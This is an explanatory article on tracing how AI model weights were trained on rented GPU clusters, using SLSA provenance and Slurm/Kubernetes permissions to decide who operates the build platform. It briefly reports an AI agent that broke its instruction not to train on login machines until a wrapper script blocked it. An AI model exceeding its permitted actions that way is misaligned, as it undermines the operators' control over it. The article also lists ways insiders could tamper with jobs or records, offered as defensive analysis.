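# Who operates the build platform when an AI lab trains on rented machines

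## What is a build platform when the product is a trained model?

A build platform is the system that turns source code and other inputs into finished software. The term comes from software supply-chain security, the study of how to ensure that the program on a user's machine is the one its makers meant to ship. Large AI models raise the same worry. The company that develops a model (a "lab") often trains it on graphics processors, or GPUs, that belong to a cloud provider, while the lab's own staff run the software that shares those GPUs out among researchers. Training produces a file of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted, and a customer or regulator may want to know how that file was made. Inspecting the file won't help much. Engineers can take an ordinary program apart and work out what it does, but *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues,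 2024), which draws on work at Google, points out that nobody can do that with a model's weights. The customer or regulator therefore has to rely on records of the training and on whoever kept them.

### Provenance, attestations and signatures

Provenance is a record of the inputs, process and platform that produced an artifact. An artifact can be any fixed blob of data, including model weights. Anyone can write provenance in a text file, and anyone can edit it afterwards, so serious schemes add a digital signature. The signer uses a hash function to compute a short number that changes if a single bit of the file changes, then combines that hash with a private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that a holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes, but it doesn't show that the contents are true.

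If a lab only signs its weights file, the signature conveys very little. SLSA's *Software attestations*, a page from the main standard in this area, describes a bare signature as carrying one bit of information, whose meaning the signer and the verifier must agree on in advance, such as "we made this" or "this passed our tests". An attestation is a signed, machine-readable statement that makes the claim explicit. Its subject identifies the artifact by its hash, and its predicate contains the claim, such as which command ran and which inputs it used. Signed provenance is one kind of attestation. Hardware makers also use the word for signed statements in which a chip reports hashes of the software that a server has loaded.

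### How SLSA models a build

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) began as an internal Google system for keeping unauthorized programs off the company's production clusters. Google published it in 2021 and soon after gave it to the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, as Chaudhuri and colleagues recount. The current version, 1.2, defines a build platform broadly as everything one must trust for the build to run faithfully, including software, hardware, people and organizations.

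The standard breaks a build into four steps.

1. A tenant, meaning a user whom the platform does not trust, asks for a build and supplies its external parameters, such as the address of a code repository and the name of a branch.
2. The control plane, the part of the platform that starts and tracks jobs, interprets those parameters, fetches the first dependencies and sets up a build environment isolated from other builds.
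3. The build's steps run inside that environment. The tenant wrote them and may do anything there, including fetch more dependencies, and the steps produce one or more output artifacts.
4. From Build Level 2 upwards, the control plane writes the provenance for the whole process and signs it.

The standard depends on keeping the tenant separate from the control plane. A tenant who wrote the provenance could falsify it, so the standard assigns that job to the control plane, which an administrator runs. An administrator is a person or program with privileged access who could tamper with builds or the control plane.

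SLSA also specifies a format for the record. Its "subject" field lists the hashes of the outputs. "externalParameters" holds what the tenant asked for, and a verifier has to check these values because they come from an untrusted party. "resolvedDependencies" lists the artifacts that the build fetched, such as the exact commit (a fixed, hashed version of the code) that a branch name pointed to at the time. Even at its highest level, SLSA requires only "best effort" completeness for this list, which is awkward when the dependency of most interest is the training data. "builder.id" identifies the build platform, in the broad sense that includes its hardware and people.

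The Build Levels grade how far a verifier can rely on the provenance. At Level 1, provenance exists and helps to catch mistakes, but it is trivial to forge. At Level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs the provenance, so a verifier can detect tampering that happens after the build. At Level 3, the platform is also hardened against tampering during the build. It prevents builds from influencing one another and keeps the tenant's build steps from accessing the signing key. A hosted platform can run on shared or dedicated infrastructure but not on an individual's workstation, so a lab's private cluster can qualify.

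No SLSA level covers an organization that sets out to make malicious software. SLSA is meant only to reduce insider risk within an organization that the consumer already trusts. That limit matters more for models than for most packages, because an outside verifier (a customer, auditor, regulator or model hub with no access to the lab's systems) may doubt the lab as a whole as well as worry about a rogue employee.

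### Training as a build

SLSA's terms apply to trained models as well as software. In the mapping used by Chaudhuri and colleagues, the training process is the build, the model is the package, and the sources and dependencies are the training framework, the code that defines the model's architecture, and the datasets. On a cluster, the build is usually a job that a researcher submits through a scheduler, most often Slurm or Kubernetes. The job may occupy hundreds of servers ("nodes"), but they form one build environment, because SLSA defines the environment of a distributed build as the collection of all the machines, containers or virtual machines that run its steps.

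The details of training make the fit worse. Software builds tend to be short, cheap and fully scripted. According to the Google team, training often involves ad hoc steps that no central configuration records, may move across several systems, and relies on specialized hardware that is hard to sandbox. Because restarting a run is expensive, many training libraries also let engineers "sideload" new data or code into a process that is already running. Level 3 requires the external parameters to be complete, so that an outside party has no other way to influence the build, and any sideloaded file violates that requirement unless the platform records it.

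A training job saves snapshots of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. When a job crashes, the next one resumes from the latest checkpoint, so a month of training may be a series of jobs. The whole series could count as one build, or each job could count as a build whose final checkpoint is a dependency of the next. The second reading is closer to SLSA's definition of a build as something that happens within a single environment, but both are interpretations, because SLSA was written with compilers in mind. A practical argument for the second is that signing every checkpoint prevents an attacker from interrupting a run and having it resume from a corrupted checkpoint. Chaudhuri and colleagues prefer this for long jobs on shared machines, though their signing library leaves it off by default because checkpoints are huge and signing them takes time.

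### What Slurm and Kubernetes do

Slurm is an open-source job scheduler that comes from scientific supercomputing. A researcher logs in to a shared login machine and submits a script whose header requests, for instance, 64 nodes for two days. A central controller queues the request, picks nodes when enough are free, and has a small program on each node start the processes under the researcher's user account. It also keeps the job's state (submitter, command, nodes, status), and most sites add an accounting database that preserves the history. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports that on one shared cluster, submission took seconds, training took minutes to days, and the wait in the queue was often the longest part. The user there was an AI agent instructed never to train on the login machines. After it broke the rule once, a wrapper script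 rejected any training command outside a Slurm job. This check is useful for provenance because a process started outside the scheduler leaves no job record from which to write a provenance record.

Kubernetes comes from web services and manages containers, which bundle a program with the libraries it needs. The user sends a central server a description of the desired state, including the container image, the command, the number of copies and the number of GPUs for each copy. Kubernetes stores the description, assigns the copies to nodes and has an agent on each node start them. It then keeps comparing what is running with what the user requested, and replaces any copies that have died. A training job that gets only 255 of its 256 nodes is useless, so labs tend to add their own scheduler on top to queue jobs. Reflection AI, an American start-up, built such a scheduler for its model Beam.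 According to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each workload specifies the size of an allocation unit, the number of units and a minimum health grade for the nodes. The scheduler ranks all workloads in one strict order and evicts or migrates lower-ranked ones when a higher-ranked one needs room.

Neither Slurm nor Kubernetes produces signed SLSA provenance by default. Somebody has to add a service that reads the job records, writes the provenance statement and holds the signing key. This is one reason "we use Slurm" doesn't answer the question of which platform built a model. SLSA makes the same point about Tekton, a build tool that runs on Kubernetes: a particular running instance can be a build platform, but the software itself cannot. A verifier has to trust a specific installation, including its machines and administrators.

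### The layers of a rented cluster

Cloud providers come in two broad kinds, the very large general ones ("hyperscalers") and newer firms that mainly rent out GPU clusters ("neoclouds"). Either may offer bare metal, meaning whole physical servers with none of the provider's software beneath the customer's operating system. The table lists the layers of such a cluster from the bottom up and shows who usually handles each when the lab runs its own scheduler, though contracts vary.

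| Layer | What it contains | Who usually runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Building and hardware | Power, cooling, racks, servers, GPUs, network switches | The provider, sometimes with a landlord of its own |
| Firmware and management controllers | Code that runs before the operating system; a small separate computer in each server for remote power control and repair | The provider |
| Host or hypervisor | Software that divides a server into virtual machines | The provider; absent on bare metal |
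| Node operating system | Linux, GPU drivers, system libraries | The lab's infrastructure team on bare metal; often the provider in a managed cluster |
| Scheduler | Slurm or Kubernetes, its queue and its records | The lab's infrastructure team |
| Job | Container image, training code, running processes | The researcher who submits it |
| Storage | Datasets, checkpoints, logs | The provider, a storage vendor or the lab |

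Storage comes last because every node reads from it and writes to it, which places it beside the stack more than on top of it. The management controllers are easy to forget because researchers never see them, and they usually sit on their own network. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes an academic cluster of 880 GPUs with a fast InfiniBand network for computation and storage and a separate, much slower Ethernet network just for managing the nodes. How much power a provider keeps through access to these controllers is a large, separate subject.

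SLSA's published version has no name for the layers beneath a build platform, but a draft of its terminology calls the host system and hardware there the "compute platform". This includes the host's operating system and any hypervisor. The draft allows the same organization or different ones to manage the two platforms. On rented bare metal, the lab installs the operating system and the provider supplies the hardware, so each company manages part of the compute platform.

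Reflection is the clearest public case of a lab running its own scheduler on machines that very probably belong to someone else. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk text, took 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. One supplier, GMI Cloud (2025), announced that Reflection would train models on its American GPU clusters. Reflection later signed contracts worth more than $7 billion with SpaceX and the neocloud Nebius for GB300 capacity until 2029, according to Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026). It is fairly safe to infer from these deals that Beam's pretraining ran on rented GPUs. Reflection is known to have kept its training data in Google's cloud storage and copied it to each cluster for production runs. The scheduler, GPUs and storage therefore probably belonged to at least three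 companies.

Other labs hand over more. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Arcee AI trained its largest model on 2,048 Nvidia B300 GPUs, in a cluster that a third company, Prime Intellect, managed for it. "Managed" could mean anything from replacing broken servers to running the scheduler, and a verifier would need to know which. A government-backed pretraining project in South Korea, which used 504 GPUs, split the work further. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) credits the telecoms company SKT with the cloud infrastructure, VAST Data with analysis of the storage system, Nvidia's Korean office with diagnosis of the drivers, and the lab Upstage with knowledge of the workload, while a separate platform, Backend.AI, scheduled the jobs. All of them had to help debug one storage problem.

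On public supercomputers, by contrast, the lab usually controls nothing below its own job. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports experiments on three such systems, all run without root, the Linux administrator account with full control of a machine. The researchers were therefore tenants in SLSA's full sense. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss model family trained on Alps, a shared production supercomputer whose operating system and GPU driver both changed during the project, first on a small test partition and then across the cluster. A provenance record that named only "Alps" would not show the change, though SLSA's format has an optional field for the versions of a platform's components.

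### An invented example: 256 rented nodes

This example is hypothetical, but its size matches Arcee's real run. A lab rents 256 bare-metal nodes with 8 GPUs each, or 2,048 GPUs in total, from a neocloud. Its infrastructure team installs Linux on the nodes, runs Slurm, and operates a small service that signs provenance. A researcher submits a training run that lasts 30 days, or about 1.47 million GPU-hours. Afterwards the lab publishes the weights with a code commit and a data manifest, which lists every piece of training data with its hash. An outside verifier then asks whether the weights came from that commit and manifest.

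In SLSA's format, the lab's provenance for the run might look like this.

| Field | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| subject | Hashes of the published weight files |
| buildType | A reference to the lab's description of how its Slurm training jobs work |
| externalParameters | Code repository and branch, location of the data manifest, training configuration |
| resolvedDependencies | Hashes of the commit, the data manifest, the container image and any starting checkpoint |
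| builder.id | An identifier for the lab's training platform |
| invocationId, startedOn, finishedOn | Slurm job number, start time and end time |

The verifier hashes the downloaded weights, compares the hash with the subject, checks the signature against the lab's public key, and checks whether the commit and manifest match the published ones. Apart from the download, this takes minutes on a laptop. If everything matches, the verifier knows that someone with access to the lab's signing key stated that these weights came from these inputs.

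The verifier could test the signed statement directly by running the job again. SLSA allows for this in principle with a "verified reproducible" build, in which two or more independent platforms corroborate each other's provenance. Here it would take another 1.47 million GPU-hours, and even a second run done faithfully would probably not give identical weights, because calculations spread over thousands of GPUs can round in a different order each time. The verifier therefore has to rely on the signed statement and trust the people who could have made it false: the researcher who launched the job, the infrastructure team that runs Slurm and holds the key, and the provider's staff, who have physical access to the machines.

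## Which party counts as the operator of the platform?

SLSA's list of roles doesn't include "platform operator", although the term appears in its account of verification. There, the operator publishes the platform's certification results so that users can decide which builders to trust. The closest role on the list is "infrastructure provider", a party who supplies software or services to the others, such as the maintainers of a build platform. In the 256-node example, both the neocloud, which supplies the servers, and the lab's infrastructure team, which maintains Slurm, fit that description. Identifying the operator therefore takes some interpretation, starting with what SLSA counts as the platform.

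### What builder.id names

SLSA defines a build platform as a "transitive closure", which means a thing together with everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. A faithful training run depends on the Slurm controller, which depends on the server beneath it and on the engineers with administrator access. The run also depends on the 256 nodes, and therefore on their firmware, their GPUs and the neocloud's technicians who can open the racks. Taken literally, the closure also includes Nvidia and whoever wrote the compiler for Slurm. SLSA sets no stopping point, but it recommends that whoever builds the platform write down a security model covering the platform's boundaries, actors and interfaces, and work out the closure from that.

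The builder.id field identifies the resulting build platform. SLSA recommends that this identifier link to documentation that explains what it covers, which Build Level the platform claims, how accurate and complete the provenance is, and which fields tenants fill in without the control plane checking them. The identifier is supposed to be the only thing that determines the Build Level, so a vague one is useless. In the example, it has to refer to this lab's Slurm installation on this neocloud's nodes.

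SLSA describes how finely to divide the identifiers as a judgement call, as long as each one reflects the trust base that consumers care about. Its example is GitHub Actions, a service that runs builds for software projects. GitHub's own machines might share a single identifier, because consumers see them all as GitHub. A "self-hosted runner", a machine that a customer attaches to the service, might need its own, because not every consumer trusts every runner. If the lab reserves some nodes for production runs and lets researchers log in to the others and edit running jobs, SLSA also requires separate identifiers for these two modes of operation and recommends separate signing identities.

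The boundary also affects what the lab must disclose. Verifiers have to check externalParameters, but values that the platform sets can go in internalParameters, an optional field that nobody needs to verify because the platform is already trusted. The infrastructure team's choice of network settings can therefore go in internalParameters if the team counts as part of the platform, but otherwise it is an external influence that Level 3 provenance must include.

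### Three candidates

The case for the infrastructure team is that, in the example, the lab's engineers administer the control plane and decide what the provenance service records. SLSA also suggests questions for assessing a build platform, such as roughly how many employees have privileged access, how often the platform changes its keys, and whether a finished build can ever lack provenance. The lab's engineers can answer these questions, but the neocloud can't because it has no account on the controller.

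Existing practice supports this answer. A guide by Tekton (2023) to reaching SLSA Level 2 includes a script that prepares Google Cloud to run a build and installs Tekton there, along with Chains, the add-on that generates provenance. The person who runs the script then has their own build platform on Google's machines. Google also sells a finished build service, Google Cloud Build, and in SLSA's example of that service, Google signs the provenance. Google's data centres can therefore hold both a platform that Google operates and one that a customer operates. Konflux's *Inspecting provenance and attestations*, part of the documentation for an open-source build system, describes builds that run on Amazon's cloud through a Red Hat service. It treats the result as Konflux's own hosted environment, though Amazon owns the machines.

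One argument for treating the cloud provider as the operator is that SLSA's requirements describe the platform as everything and everyone "that can influence the build", and all 1.47 million GPU-hours of the run take place on the provider's machines. The lab's engineers can't guarantee that technicians at another company didn't tamper with the job. Physical access is the first item in SLSA's list of ways an employee might use privileged access to influence a build, and on a rented cluster the people with physical access mostly work for the provider. The provider is also more independent, since it is a separate company with its own reputation to lose, whereas a verifier who doubts the lab gains little from the lab's word about its own training run.

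This reasoning makes operators of far too many parties. Nvidia can influence the build through its drivers, and the neocloud's landlord can let somebody into the building. Both belong in the closure, which means that a verifier has to trust them, but neither runs a build platform in any ordinary sense. A neocloud that accepted the title of operator would also have to answer for provenance it isn't equipped to write. On bare metal, it knows which servers it rented to whom and for how long, but it ordinarily has no record of the code commit, data manifest or container image that the verifier in the example asked about.

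A third answer is that each company operates a different platform. SLSA's *Build Environment track*, the working draft, is most naturally read this way. It lets different organizations manage the build platform and the compute platform beneath it, and it lists separate requirements for each. The draft separates the two because build platforms often rely on public clouds to manage their machines, which adds the cloud's components to the trusted computing base, the set of things that have to work properly for any security claim to hold. In the example, the lab would operate the build platform and the neocloud the compute platform, or at least its hardware.

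This is the most accurate of the three descriptions of who does what, but its basis is weak. SLSA's draft *Build Environment track* warns that its text may be modified, replaced or discarded at any time, and its levels don't yet cover bare metal. An earlier version had a heading for distributed builds, which include a 256-node job, with only "TODO" under it. Splitting the platforms also doesn't settle who is responsible for builder.id, because that one identifier covers everything a verifier must trust, including the compute platform. Somebody still has to write its documentation and take responsibility for it, and only the lab is in a position to do that.

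### Running the job and writing its record

SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* gives another test of who matters, besides SLSA's definition of the platform. Its entry on self-hosted runners addresses which Build Level a project can claim when its builds run on its own machine under somebody else's service. The level's requirements apply to the transitive closure of the systems "responsible for informing the provenance". That is narrower than everything that can influence the build, because a machine could do all the work of a build and still have no part in writing the provenance.

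The FAQ discusses self-hosted runners, where an outside company runs the control plane and the software's producer owns the machine. When an AI lab trains on a rented cluster, the lab is the producer, but it runs the control plane and an outside company owns the machines. The FAQ's reasoning still applies because it depends only on which system supplies the record, though the FAQ may not have been written with this arrangement in mind.

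To apply it to the example, we also assume that the Slurm controller and the signing service run on two servers in the lab's own office, and that the lab rents only the 256 nodes.

If the controller writes the provenance, the signing service reads Slurm's record when the job ends and signs a statement based on it. The FAQ imposes no requirements on a runner that the platform only calls on to do work, so by that reading the nodes, and therefore the neocloud, are not part of the platform. The platform definition still includes the neocloud, because a technician who tampered with the training process on one node could change the weights without changing the controller's record.

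That result changes if the lab moves the two office servers onto machines rented from the same neocloud. The systems that inform the provenance then depend on the neocloud's hardware, so the FAQ's transitive closure includes the provider again. The hashes of the weights are also a problem. A Slurm controller never handles the weights, so a node or the storage system has to supply either the hashes or the files. SLSA lets tenants supply the hashes of a build's outputs because a tenant could always write a job that copies a chosen file to its output, and so gains nothing by lying about the hashes. That reasoning applies to the researcher, who is allowed to choose what the job does, but not to the neocloud, which has no such permission.

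If a program on one of the nodes writes and signs the provenance instead, the orchestrating platform is irrelevant under the FAQ, and every requirement applies to the runner. The provider now falls inside the platform under both tests, because the record depends on its hardware. The lab's controller falls outside, which is odd because it chose the nodes and started the job, but the lab's engineers remain inside because they administer the nodes' operating system. If the program is the training launcher and runs under the researcher's own account, the researcher is a tenant writing the record of her own job, so the provenance can't rise above Level 1.

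In a mixed design, the controller gives a node a short-lived credential, which the node uses to get a signature for this job alone. The FAQ treats trust as shared and applies the requirements to both the controller and the nodes, so the provider is again part of the platform. This design also makes it harder to meet the Level 3 rule that the build environment must not be able to reach signing secrets. All 256 nodes form one environment, so if the job runs directly on them, no node has a safe place for the credential. The lab would at least have to confine the job to containers or virtual machines and keep the credential outside them.

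| Who writes the provenance | Where the FAQ places the requirements | Is the neocloud inside, by the FAQ? | Is it inside, by the platform definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller, in the lab's office | The controller and signing service | No | Yes |
| The controller, on the neocloud's machines | The controller and signing service, with what lies beneath them | Yes | Yes |
| A program on a node | The node | Yes | Yes |
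| A node, with a credential from the controller | Both | Yes | Yes |

The tests produce different results only in the top row, but that row is roughly what a careful lab would build, because it keeps the signing key away from the rented machines. In that setup, the lab could claim a level under the FAQ even if the neocloud had met none of the requirements. SLSA's text elsewhere leaves room for this, since even at Level 3 a build may call out to a remote service or a self-hosted runner beyond the platform's trust boundary. That allowance is modest when a software build sends one step to another machine, but for a training run it would put all 1.47 million GPU-hours outside the platform that claims the level.

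The two tests are compatible if the FAQ determines which systems must meet a level's requirements and the platform definition determines whom the verifier is relying on, whether or not anyone has assessed them. SLSA's documentation describes the same gap between what is assessed and what is trusted when it explains the need for the Build Environment track: the existing Build track assumes full trust in the build environment and has no requirements for checking its integrity. A lab therefore shouldn't use the FAQ to leave its cloud provider out of the documentation behind builder.id, because even if the lab is entitled to the level, its verifiers are still trusting that provider.

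Neither test identifies the operator. When a node writes the record, the neocloud's hardware matters more, but the company's staff still don't administer the program that writes it.

### Is a lab's own cluster "hosted"?

SLSA Level 2 requires a hosted build platform, and SLSA's examples are GitHub Actions, Google Cloud Build and Travis CI, which are all services that one company runs for others. A reader could conclude from these examples alone that a lab's own cluster doesn't count as hosted, which would limit the lab's provenance to Level 1 however well it ran the cluster.

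The wording of the requirement doesn't support that conclusion, because it rules out an individual's workstation but doesn't specify who must own the infrastructure or whether outsiders can use it. SLSA also accepts a special-purpose platform that serves a single software project, and a note to the provenance format extends its model to platforms with only one tenant. The Build Environment draft is more explicit, since its opening example of a hosted build platform includes both a public service like GitHub Actions and an internal enterprise system for building and testing software.

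Some companies read it this way too. AdaCore (2026), a maker of programming tools, claims Build Level 3, which includes the hosting requirement, for its own build system. Because this is a vendor's claim about itself, it is little more than evidence of how people interpret the word. SignPath, a company that signs software for others, is more cautious. For provenance that it signs itself, it guarantees that the build system is hosted in the cloud, with GitHub and GitLab as examples. When a customer connects a self-managed build system, whoever signs the provenance has to confirm that instead. SignPath doesn't rule out self-managed systems but declines to vouch for them, which seems right for an outsider that can't inspect them.

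So a lab's Slurm cluster meets the requirement, whether the lab rents or owns it. A single rented eight-GPU node that one researcher administers alone is a harder case. It has every weakness that the rule excludes workstations to avoid, because the person who runs the build also controls the machine and can rewrite its records. Being in a data centre is therefore not enough to make it hosted.

### Researchers as untrusted tenants

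Calling a colleague down the corridor "untrusted" means that the provenance should be accurate even if she would prefer it not to be, and isn't a judgment of her character.

Employees fit this role. SLSA lists use within a single organization as the simplest application of the standard, and one of its examples is a large company that requires two people to review every production change across hundreds or thousands of employees. It lists deterring adversaries who have something to lose, such as employees who could be fired, as a benefit of Level 2. Level 3 is meant to prevent tampering during the build by insiders as well as by strangers with stolen passwords. These provisions would not make sense if SLSA treated every employee as trusted.

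A researcher is a tenant if she can submit jobs and choose their code and data but has neither root access to the nodes nor permission to edit Slurm's records. With either one, she is an administrator, whatever her job title. The same person can be a tenant on the production cluster and an administrator on a test cluster that she set up herself.

Separating the infrastructure team from the researchers protects the record from a researcher acting alone, but both groups have the same employer, and a chief executive could instruct both. SLSA's guidance on verification also says that Level 3 doesn't cover compromise of the build platform itself, for instance by a malicious insider, so it doesn't protect against the engineers who run the control plane, even when the lab is honest. Inside the lab, it makes sense to call the infrastructure team the operator and the researchers its tenants. An outside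 verifier should treat the lab as the operator, because the verifier has no separate relationship with the team and would hold the company responsible if the provenance were false.

### A rule for naming the operator

The operator is the organization whose administrators can change the control plane, meaning the systems that start the job and write its provenance. One way to identify the operator is to ask who could add or remove a field in the next job's provenance without anyone else's permission. A supplier is any other party whose people, hardware or software could alter the job or its record. A tenant can submit jobs and set their parameters but can't change the control plane, the nodes' system software or the signing service.

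"Supplier" isn't a SLSA role, but it is useful here because "infrastructure provider" covers both the neocloud and the lab's own team. The roles in four common arrangements are as follows.

| Arrangement | Operator | Main supplier | Tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab runs Slurm and the signing service on rented bare metal | The lab, through its infrastructure team | The cloud provider | The lab's researchers |
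| The lab does the same on machines it owns, in its own building | The lab, through its infrastructure team | The hardware makers | The lab's researchers |
| A cloud provider runs a complete training service and signs the provenance | The cloud provider | The hardware makers | The lab's researchers |
| A lab uses a public supercomputer without administrator access | The computing centre | The hardware makers | The lab's researchers |

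A lab that trains at a supercomputer centre is a tenant there, so if the centre doesn't produce provenance, the lab can't make up for it by signing its own. The lab's statement may be true, but under SLSA it is a Level 1 record.

Suppliers don't ordinarily sign the lab's provenance, so a verifier should be able to find them in the documentation behind builder.id, which should name the cloud provider and state what the provider runs. There is a precedent for disclosing whose machines ran a build. A certificate from a GitHub Actions build, reproduced on the software blog Engineer in Tokyo, includes the value "github-hosted", which distinguishes GitHub's own machines from a customer's. A lab can similarly disclose that its build ran on a neocloud's machines.

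The rule is hard to apply when two companies share the control plane. Suppose the cloud provider runs Slurm as a managed service while the lab runs the signing service. The provider starts the jobs and keeps their records, and the lab turns those records into provenance. SLSA permits a separate provenance generator as long as it reads its data directly from the build platform, but the lab is then signing a statement whose contents the provider can change. The FAQ's treatment of shared trust fits this case best. Each company is the operator of the part it runs, and the documentation should make clear which company could have falsified which field. Prime Intellect's management of Arcee's cluster may have been such an arrangement.

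The Build Environment draft places container orchestrators, such as Kubernetes, in the compute platform, as the component that a build platform calls on for machines. But on many clusters the orchestrator also queues and starts the jobs, which makes it part of the control plane. The draft's division works fairly well when a lab runs its own scheduler on top of a provider's managed Kubernetes, because the scheduler belongs to the build platform and Kubernetes to the compute platform. Without a separate scheduler, Kubernetes belongs to both, and whoever administers it should count as an operator because Kubernetes is starting the training jobs.

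A single Reflection scheduler could also send jobs to both SpaceX's GPUs and Nebius's. If the platform is defined by who runs the control plane, this would be one platform, and Reflection would be its operator. But the supplier would vary by job, and some verifiers might accept one supplier and refuse the other. By SLSA's reasoning about self-hosted runners, the lab should then use a separate builder.id for each cloud and a third for any job that ran across both.

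The roles are harder to separate in the smallest labs. In a company of five, the person who launches the training run may also administer Slurm and hold the signing key. The company is still the operator, but it has no tenants, and the provenance isn't protected from the person whose run it describes. Hiring a separate administrator would fix this, as would moving to a service that the cloud provider operates. In the second case, the provider becomes the operator and the five people at the company become tenants.

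## Who inside the lab can change a job or its records?

Whether a researcher is really a tenant depends on the particular cluster's permissions. Slurm and Kubernetes both have several levels of authority, and people can also gain authority through the underlying Linux machines, whatever their role in the scheduler. This section again uses the 256-node example, in which the lab keeps the Slurm controller and the signing service on two servers in its office and rents the training nodes. If the provider managed the scheduler instead, its staff would hold many of these roles too.

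### Authority in Slurm

An ordinary Slurm user can submit jobs, cancel them and change a few of their settings. Her jobs run under her own Linux account, so she can also change what they do in ways Slurm doesn't fully record. Slurm keeps a copy of the script she submitted, but that script usually runs Python files in a shared directory, and she can edit those files while the job waits in the queue. She can also start extra processes inside a running job. Many sites let her log in to the job's nodes over SSH, the standard remote command line, until the job ends. The accounting records may list an extra process as another step of the job, but they don't show which files it changed.

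Slurm's *User Permissions* describes three roles above the ordinary user. A coordinator manages a Slurm "account", a group of users whose usage the scheduler counts together, such as a lab's pretraining team. Coordinators can add users to the group, change its limits up to those of the parent account, and cancel, requeue or reassign other people's jobs within it. An operator can add, change or remove any user or account in the accounting database, appoint more operators, and create or delete reservations, which set nodes aside. The term is confusing here because a Slurm operator is an employee with a certain database setting, while the platform operator is the whole lab. An administrator has all of an operator's powers and can also change anything on the controller as if logged in as root or as SlurmUser, the Linux account that runs the controller program.

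Most of the practical power lies in *scontrol*, a Slurm command-line tool. According to its manual page, it can view and change jobs, job steps, nodes, partitions (named groups of nodes with their own queue and rules) and the configuration of the whole system. Most of its commands work only for root or an administrator, and anyone else gets an error message.

Slurm takes these roles from its database, so job titles and group names have no effect. In a 2018 post to Slurm's mailing list, *SLURM Operator Role (to cancel SLURM Jobs)*, Buckley described a user in an account called "jobadmin" who got a "permission denied" error when trying to cancel a colleague's job. A lab that has to tell an auditor who its administrators are should export the list from the database rather than rely on the staff directory.

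The export would still miss some people who can change a job or its records. Anyone with root access on the controller can change what the signing service reads by replacing the controller program or editing its saved state. Anyone who controls the accounting database can rewrite the history of past jobs, and the signing service would read the altered history if it takes its information from there days later. If the service reads from the controller as each job starts and ends, there is much less time for edits.

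Giving a researcher root on one compute node, even just for debugging, could give her authority over the entire cluster. Slurm usually relies on MUNGE, a small program that issues credentials stating which user a request comes from. Slurm's *Quick Start Administrator Guide* tells administrators to put the same MUNGE key on every node. Root can read every file on a node, so it can read the key. Anyone who can read the key can create credentials for any user, including an administrator. In the example, the lab would have the key in at least 257 places, counting the controller.

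### Authority in Kubernetes

In Kubernetes, nearly every request goes through a central API server, which checks it against role-based access control (RBAC) rules that define who may do what to which objects. Researchers usually get rights in one namespace, a named section of the cluster. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* presents RBAC as the way to limit users and workloads to the access they need. It also warns administrators to understand where somebody could use a small permission to obtain a larger one (privilege escalation).

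Permission to launch jobs can also give a researcher access to credentials. A pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers, can load secrets stored in its namespace and act under the service accounts there, which are identities for programs. A researcher who can create pods can usually do both. If the lab kept its signing service's credentials in the researchers' namespace, researchers could sign their own provenance without anyone changing an access rule. According to Kubernetes' own guidance, the default settings also grant access that some clusters don't need, so a lab has to review them.

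Someone with the built-in cluster-admin role can change any object in the cluster, including the access rules. Kubernetes stores these objects in a database called etcd, and anyone who writes to etcd directly bypasses the API server's checks and audit log. A less obvious way to change a job is through an admission webhook, a program that the API server calls before it accepts a new object. Some webhooks can modify the object. A lab might use one to add network settings to every job, but whoever controls the webhook could also swap the container image or add a setting the researcher didn't request.

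The table assumes that the signing service assembles provenance from the scheduler's records and that researchers can't reach it.

| Role or access | What it can change | Would the provenance show the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Slurm: ordinary user | The code, data and settings of her own jobs, and their running processes | Submitted values, yes; edits to a running job, only if the platform records them |
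| Slurm: coordinator | Users and limits in one account; can cancel, requeue or reassign its jobs | A restart, if each start gets its own record; usually not who ordered it |
| Slurm: operator | Users, accounts and other database objects; reservations | No |
| Slurm: administrator | All of the above, and anything on the controller | Only if the signing service had already saved the original values |
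| Slurm: SlurmUser, or root on the controller | Job state, and for root the controller program itself | No |
| Slurm: control of the accounting database | The history of past jobs | Only if the lab signed the provenance before the edit, so that the two disagree |
| Slurm: root on a node, or possession of the authentication key | Processes and files on that node; with the key, requests in anyone's name | No |
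| Kubernetes: namespace user | Jobs in her namespace, and often its secrets | As for an ordinary Slurm user |
| Kubernetes: cluster-admin | Any object in the cluster, including access rules | Only if the signing service had already saved the original values |
| Kubernetes: write access to etcd | Stored state, without passing through the API server | No |
| Kubernetes: control of an admission webhook | Jobs as users submit them | Yes, if the service reads the job as accepted; no, if it reads the original request |
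| Kubernetes: root on a node | Processes, files and credentials on that node | No |

### The project owner and the platform administrator

SLSA describes two threats that correspond to the top and bottom of this table. In both, a fictional service called Awesome Builder is building a package called MyPackage when an adversary enters the running build by SSH and changes it. The standard treats the two cases differently.

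In one SLSA example, the adversary owns the MyPackage project, and Awesome Builder lets project owners debug their builds over SSH. The adversary is a tenant whose extensive privileges are limited to the project and don't extend to the platform. SLSA's solution relies on a Level 3 rule that a platform may not open any service that allows remote influence on a build unless it captures every such interaction in externalParameters. The provenance would therefore show the SSH session and what the owner did in it. The verifier would reject the package because the provenance contains a parameter beyond the expected repository and branch.

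In the example, the project owner is the researcher who logs in to one of her job's nodes on day 12 and edits a file. For the provenance to meet Level 3, the platform has to record the session. This is hard to do well, because a single typed command can download and run a program of any length, and the verifier can't learn much from a list of keystrokes about what that program did to the weights. Blocking the login is easier. The researcher still needs to know how her run is going, but the lab can send logs and measurements to a separate machine, where she can read them without write access to the nodes.

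In the other threat, the adversary has gained an administrator's permissions. Awesome Builder lets on-call engineers log in to build machines to debug production problems, and the adversary uses this access to modify a build in progress. SLSA says the platform must have controls to prevent and detect this abuse, such as two-person approvals and audit logs. Consumers should refuse the platform's provenance unless they trust those controls, and SLSA's Build Levels do not establish whether the controls are good enough.

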